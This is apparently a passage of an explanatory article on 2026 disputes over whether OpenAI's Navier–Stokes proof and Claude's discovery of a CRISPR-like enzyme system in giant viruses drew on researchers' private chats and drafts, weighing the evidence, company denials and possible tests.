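He gave two more reasons for concern. Most researchers had favoured methods from the theory of quantum games, so it surprised him that Astra chose the same route he had. He also did not turn off the setting that lets OpenAI train on his chats until June 29, so earlier chats may have remained available. He did not claim to have proof and asked OpenAI to disclose the basis for its denial. By September 10 the company had not publicly responded.

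The choice of route is weaker evidence that the model used the chats than it seems, because Thom and Kun had published their route. A model could have learned it from the paper, and there is no particular reason to expect a model to favor quantum games as the field does. A step in Astra's proof that Thom had worked out with ChatGPT and never published would be stronger evidence.

### The Navier–Stokes problem

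The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, is to determine whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time, which mathematicians call blowing up. Of the problem's four official versions, A and B require a proof that the motion stays smooth when no outside force acts on the fluid. C and D require a proof that it can blow up, and they allow a smooth outside force.

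On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a proof of C and D. Twelve hours earlier, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic researcher working in a personal capacity, had published several related results. One was that a smooth force can cause blowup in the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity (internal friction). Buckmaster and Alpöge had worked for about a year with several AI models, including Claude and OpenAI's Codex.

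| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| August 15 | Buckmaster and Alpöge make their breakthrough on the Euler equations |
| August 22 | They have a version checked in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs |
| August 28 | OpenAI begins training a new internal model |
| September 1 | OpenAI hears rumours that two Millennium problems have been solved and puts its agents to work |
| September 5 | The agents reach a proof for Navier–Stokes |
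| September 6 | OpenAI finishes checking it in Lean and contacts the pair |
| September 7 | Buckmaster and Alpöge publish, just before midnight |
| September 8 | OpenAI publishes |

Both teams' proofs passed a formal check in Lean, and nobody had published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem before. OpenAI accepts that Buckmaster and Alpöge were first with the forced Euler result. Whether OpenAI's system benefited from their unpublished work remains in dispute.

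Buckmaster said in a statement that he had asked OpenAI whether its model had trained on, or had access to, the Codex sessions where the pair had put all their drafts. OpenAI's staff told him that the model did not look up user data. When he asked again about training, he got no answer. But Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* also quotes him as writing "I do not know whether our data was used" and reports that he said he was not accusing anyone. He had not seen OpenAI's proof at that point.

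In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI said that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before publication, and that nobody had accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It added that it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, though it considered this unlikely.

De-identified data is information from which a company has removed whatever identifies the user. This protects people's privacy but does little to protect their ideas, because removing the names from a draft proof leaves the proof intact.

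Smithsonian Magazine reports that the next evening the company went further, telling the New York Times that it was "impossible" for anything Buckmaster had typed into Codex during the previous two months to have affected the system, even through training. The two statements are compatible because the second covers a shorter period. If true, the second statement rules out any influence from the prompts behind the August breakthrough, which matter most. It does not cover the earlier part of the year-long project, and it mentions only Buckmaster's prompts, not Alpöge's.

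### A shared route with a public source

Buckmaster had been alarmed to hear that OpenAI's proof used a force, because he knew of almost nobody else attacking the problem that way. The approach came from Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who by 2023 had proved that a version of the Euler equations can blow up under an irregular force. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that they combine an infinite series of layers, each a well-behaved solution with a smooth force, into a solution that blows up. The combined force can still be irregular, but both AI-assisted teams found ways to keep it smooth.

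The magazine reports that both teams relied heavily on this work. Buckmaster says the same of his own team, and thinks Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal for the work. The approach was public, and OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet while they worked, so they could have got it from the literature. The official problem also lists the versions with a force.

OpenAI also argues that the proofs differ significantly. The Euler theorems differ too, because OpenAI's agents showed that a fluid can blow up with no force. This result is harder, since a force of zero is also a smooth force. Buckmaster and Alpöge had not proved it, so the agents can't have copied the proof from the pair's drafts, although they could have used ideas from them. The argument is less helpful for Navier–Stokes, where OpenAI's proof does use a force. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that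 the approaches appeared to be different. He has an interest in saying so, but both proofs are now public and other mathematicians can compare them.

OpenAI says it started the project partly because of the rumour and partly because of its new model's strong results. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, compares this to computer security, where a rumour that a program has a flaw can be enough for someone to set AI agents looking for it. Knowing that a solution exists is useful even to someone who knows nothing else about it, because it makes an expensive search seem worthwhile.

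By OpenAI's account, the agents didn't learn from the rumour which answer to aim for. The company gave some groups versions A and B of the problem and others C and D, and it also tried the other open Millennium problems. After the agents solved the Euler problem, OpenAI's researchers moved more of them to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler solution and passed useful ideas between groups. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents working at once. So even if the agents found the proof, people chose where to direct the effort and helped guide it.

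Judging by the public evidence, OpenAI's proof probably draws heavily on the work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, but there is little evidence that any of it came from their private drafts.

### An enzyme system in giant viruses

Two weeks later, Anthropic faced a similar complaint. In *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (September 23, 2026), the company said that Claude had made the discovery autonomously, "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The system, which Anthropic named ART, is built around a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. The enzyme's gene sits next to a gene for another protein and a row of repeated DNA sequences. The repeats resemble those of CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted for gene editing.

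About 950 agents spent 21 hours searching genetic databases. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* describes how they collected over 200,000 possible reverse transcriptases, narrowed these to about 3,500 candidate systems, and examined about twenty more closely. One agent noticed the repeats beside a gene that earlier studies had described.

The repeats are real, and when Anthropic's scientists put them into *E. coli*, the bacteria produced small RNA molecules from them. But nobody has shown that the enzyme is active or that it uses those molecules, so any comparison with CRISPR as a tool is still speculation.

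Whether the system was already known depends on whose knowledge counts. According to Infobae's *Una IA encontró algo nuevo dentro de un virus* (2026), Anthropic's paper acknowledges that a 2021 study of a virus called MarsHill had identified the enzyme and proposed an RNA associated with it. That study did not describe the repeats or the second gene. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, says he found the same systems in 2022. He and his colleagues had not published the work, but had nicknamed the systems "jumbotrons" after the jumbo phages (giant viruses) that carry them.

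As far as anyone has shown, the system was new to the scientific literature, but other specialists had already heard about it. The bioengineer Seth Shipman says in The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) that he and others had talked with Rodríguez Mestre about these systems for years. In 2023, a company that Rodríguez Mestre had advised also filed a patent covering the enzymes.

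Rodríguez Mestre had used Claude extensively and had shared drafts of his dissertation and of a paper on the jumbotrons with it. He told elDiarioAR (*Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le robó sus ideas*) that Claude could access practically everything, including the laboratory's shared folders and his emails with collaborators, but that he had no proof it had used any of this. Anthropic said it knew of no published description of the system. It also said that Claude was not trained on any user transcripts and that the company's biology team had no access to them.

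In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Rodríguez Mestre says he is not claiming that Anthropic deliberately took his work. He thinks training on his data could be the explanation, but considers it more likely that Anthropic's scientists knew more beforehand, and directed the search more, than "autonomous discovery" suggests. Anthropic has not published its exact prompts. Its scientists gave the agents five examples of reverse transcriptases, and four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists and experts in the field.

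### Could Claude have seen the repeats for itself?

Anthropic's own tests provide some evidence that it could. According to Infobae, the agent remarked in the session log that it could see the repeats by eye in the raw DNA. It then counted them, measured the gaps between them and searched the literature.

The researchers later gave the same DNA to seven of Anthropic's models and asked them to describe the system. When the DNA was in the prompt, the four most capable models noticed the repeats in at least 90% of attempts. When it was in files and the models had analysis tools, one of them noticed the repeats in only 32% of attempts. In 39% of those attempts, the model never read a stretch of DNA long enough to contain more than one repeat.

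If the models had only recalled that this enzyme comes with repeats, the amount of DNA they read should have mattered less. The result is good evidence that they found the repeats in the data, although the DNA might also have prompted a model to recall something it had learned. The result doesn't explain why the agents picked this system from thousands of candidates, the step where human direction could have made the most difference.

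Rodríguez Mestre also found it striking that Claude had used data from the same 2022 experiment as his group, which recorded the viral RNA in bacteria infected by a jumbo phage. Anyone who had noticed the repeats would want that sort of data, so the coincidence is modest unless many similar experiments were available. In the same week, a team that included Stanford researchers reported similar repeats beside a different family of enzymes. They had used a model trained only on DNA, so its training data could not have included anyone's drafts.

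Gottweis, Penades and colleagues (2025) describe a similar coincidence in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*. They asked an AI system how certain genetic elements spread between species of bacteria, a question they had already answered in unpublished experiments. The system's top hypothesis matched their answer, which they took as a sign of its ability. Such a match can impress or alarm us, depending on whether we think the system could have seen the unpublished work.

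### Routes, dates and assurances

A shared route is stronger evidence that a model has seen a researcher's private drafts when little else could explain it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model takes the researcher's unusual route 90% of the time if it has seen the drafts, 60% if it has read only the researcher's published papers, and 5% if it has seen neither. The route is then 18 times as likely from a model that has seen the drafts as from one that has seen neither, but only 1.5 times as likely as from one that has read only the published papers. The second comparison is the relevant one for both Thom and Buckmaster, because their routes were in print.

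An answer that shared a detail found only in the drafts would be much stronger evidence, especially if the detail were arbitrary, such as a mistake or an odd choice of notation. Thom's and Buckmaster's concerns don't rest on such a detail.

Dates are better at ruling out an influence than at showing one, but they rule out very little in the Navier–Stokes case, because OpenAI began training its model 13 days after the pair's breakthrough and switched to a further trained version during the project. This makes OpenAI's later denial especially important.

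The companies' assurances differ in what they cover.

| Who said it | What they denied | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Sellke, to Thom | "That", which might mean access, training or both | Whether the chats entered the training data |
| OpenAI, September 8 | That its researchers or agents saw the pair's unpublished work | Whether de-identified data helped train its models |
| OpenAI, September 9 | Any influence from Buckmaster's Codex prompts over two months | Earlier prompts, and Alpöge's |
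| Anthropic, September 27 | Training on user transcripts, or access to them by its biologists | What its scientists already knew and how they directed the search |

Companies know things about their training data that outsiders don't, and an employee or a court could expose a false denial. But they also have a lot to lose by admitting that they trained on a customer's unpublished work. A precise denial deserves more weight than a vague one because it is easier to disprove. OpenAI admitted, against its own interest, that it could not rule out an influence, which is good evidence that user data can reach its models in some form.

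### What a checked proof leaves out

The program Lean checks that every step of a proof follows from the ones before. People still have to confirm that the statement in Lean means the same as the original problem, but after that there is little doubt that the theorem is true. Lean checks only the logic, not whether somebody else proved the theorem first, so a copied proof would also pass.

Translating a proof into Lean may remove evidence of its source. Labels like those that revealed the source of a First Proof solution could easily disappear when a model rewrites the argument as code. Anyone investigating a proof's origin should therefore also ask for the earliest version the system wrote.

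Woit (2026), in *A Modest Proposal*, argues that mathematicians should follow experimental science in requiring a detailed account of how AI agents reached a result. For Navier–Stokes, he wants to know which agents OpenAI used, what training data they had, and what prompts OpenAI gave them and when. A reader of his blog objected that nobody asks human mathematicians to make their inspiration reproducible. Woit replied that reproducibility wasn't the point, and that mathematicians need to understand how these new tools get their results. A group set up to advise OpenAI on releasing mathematical results has also called for such details.

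Complete logs would settle some of the arguments by showing whether a person had suggested using a force or pointed Claude towards jumbo phages, and which papers the agents opened. But they would not reveal what a model had already learned in training, and a model's written reasoning often leaves out things that influenced it.

Training records could show whether a particular chat was in the data. Investigators would have to search for the ideas as well as the exact words, because a company may have reworded the chats or used them to generate other training material. A thorough search that found nothing would be strong evidence against an influence through training. If the search found the chat, we still wouldn't know whether it had affected the answer. Influence functions could help estimate that, but so far researchers have applied them to much simpler answers than a long proof.

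The most direct test would be to retrain the model without the disputed data and give it the same problem. If the model still solved it, that would show the data weren't necessary. A failure would be harder to interpret, because a model that solves a problem in half its attempts will fail twice in a row a quarter of the time. Repeating the attempt could also be expensive. Bubeck estimated the computing cost of OpenAI's project at several million dollars, which didn't include training a new model.

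Researchers could run a much cheaper test for the enzyme by giving the same DNA to another company's open-weight model, which is unlikely to have been trained on Rodríguez Mestre's conversations with Claude. If that model identified the repeats about as often as Claude did, recall would not be needed to explain Claude's result. To test the search as well, they could give the model Anthropic's original prompt and check whether it selected the same system, but Anthropic would first have to publish the prompt.
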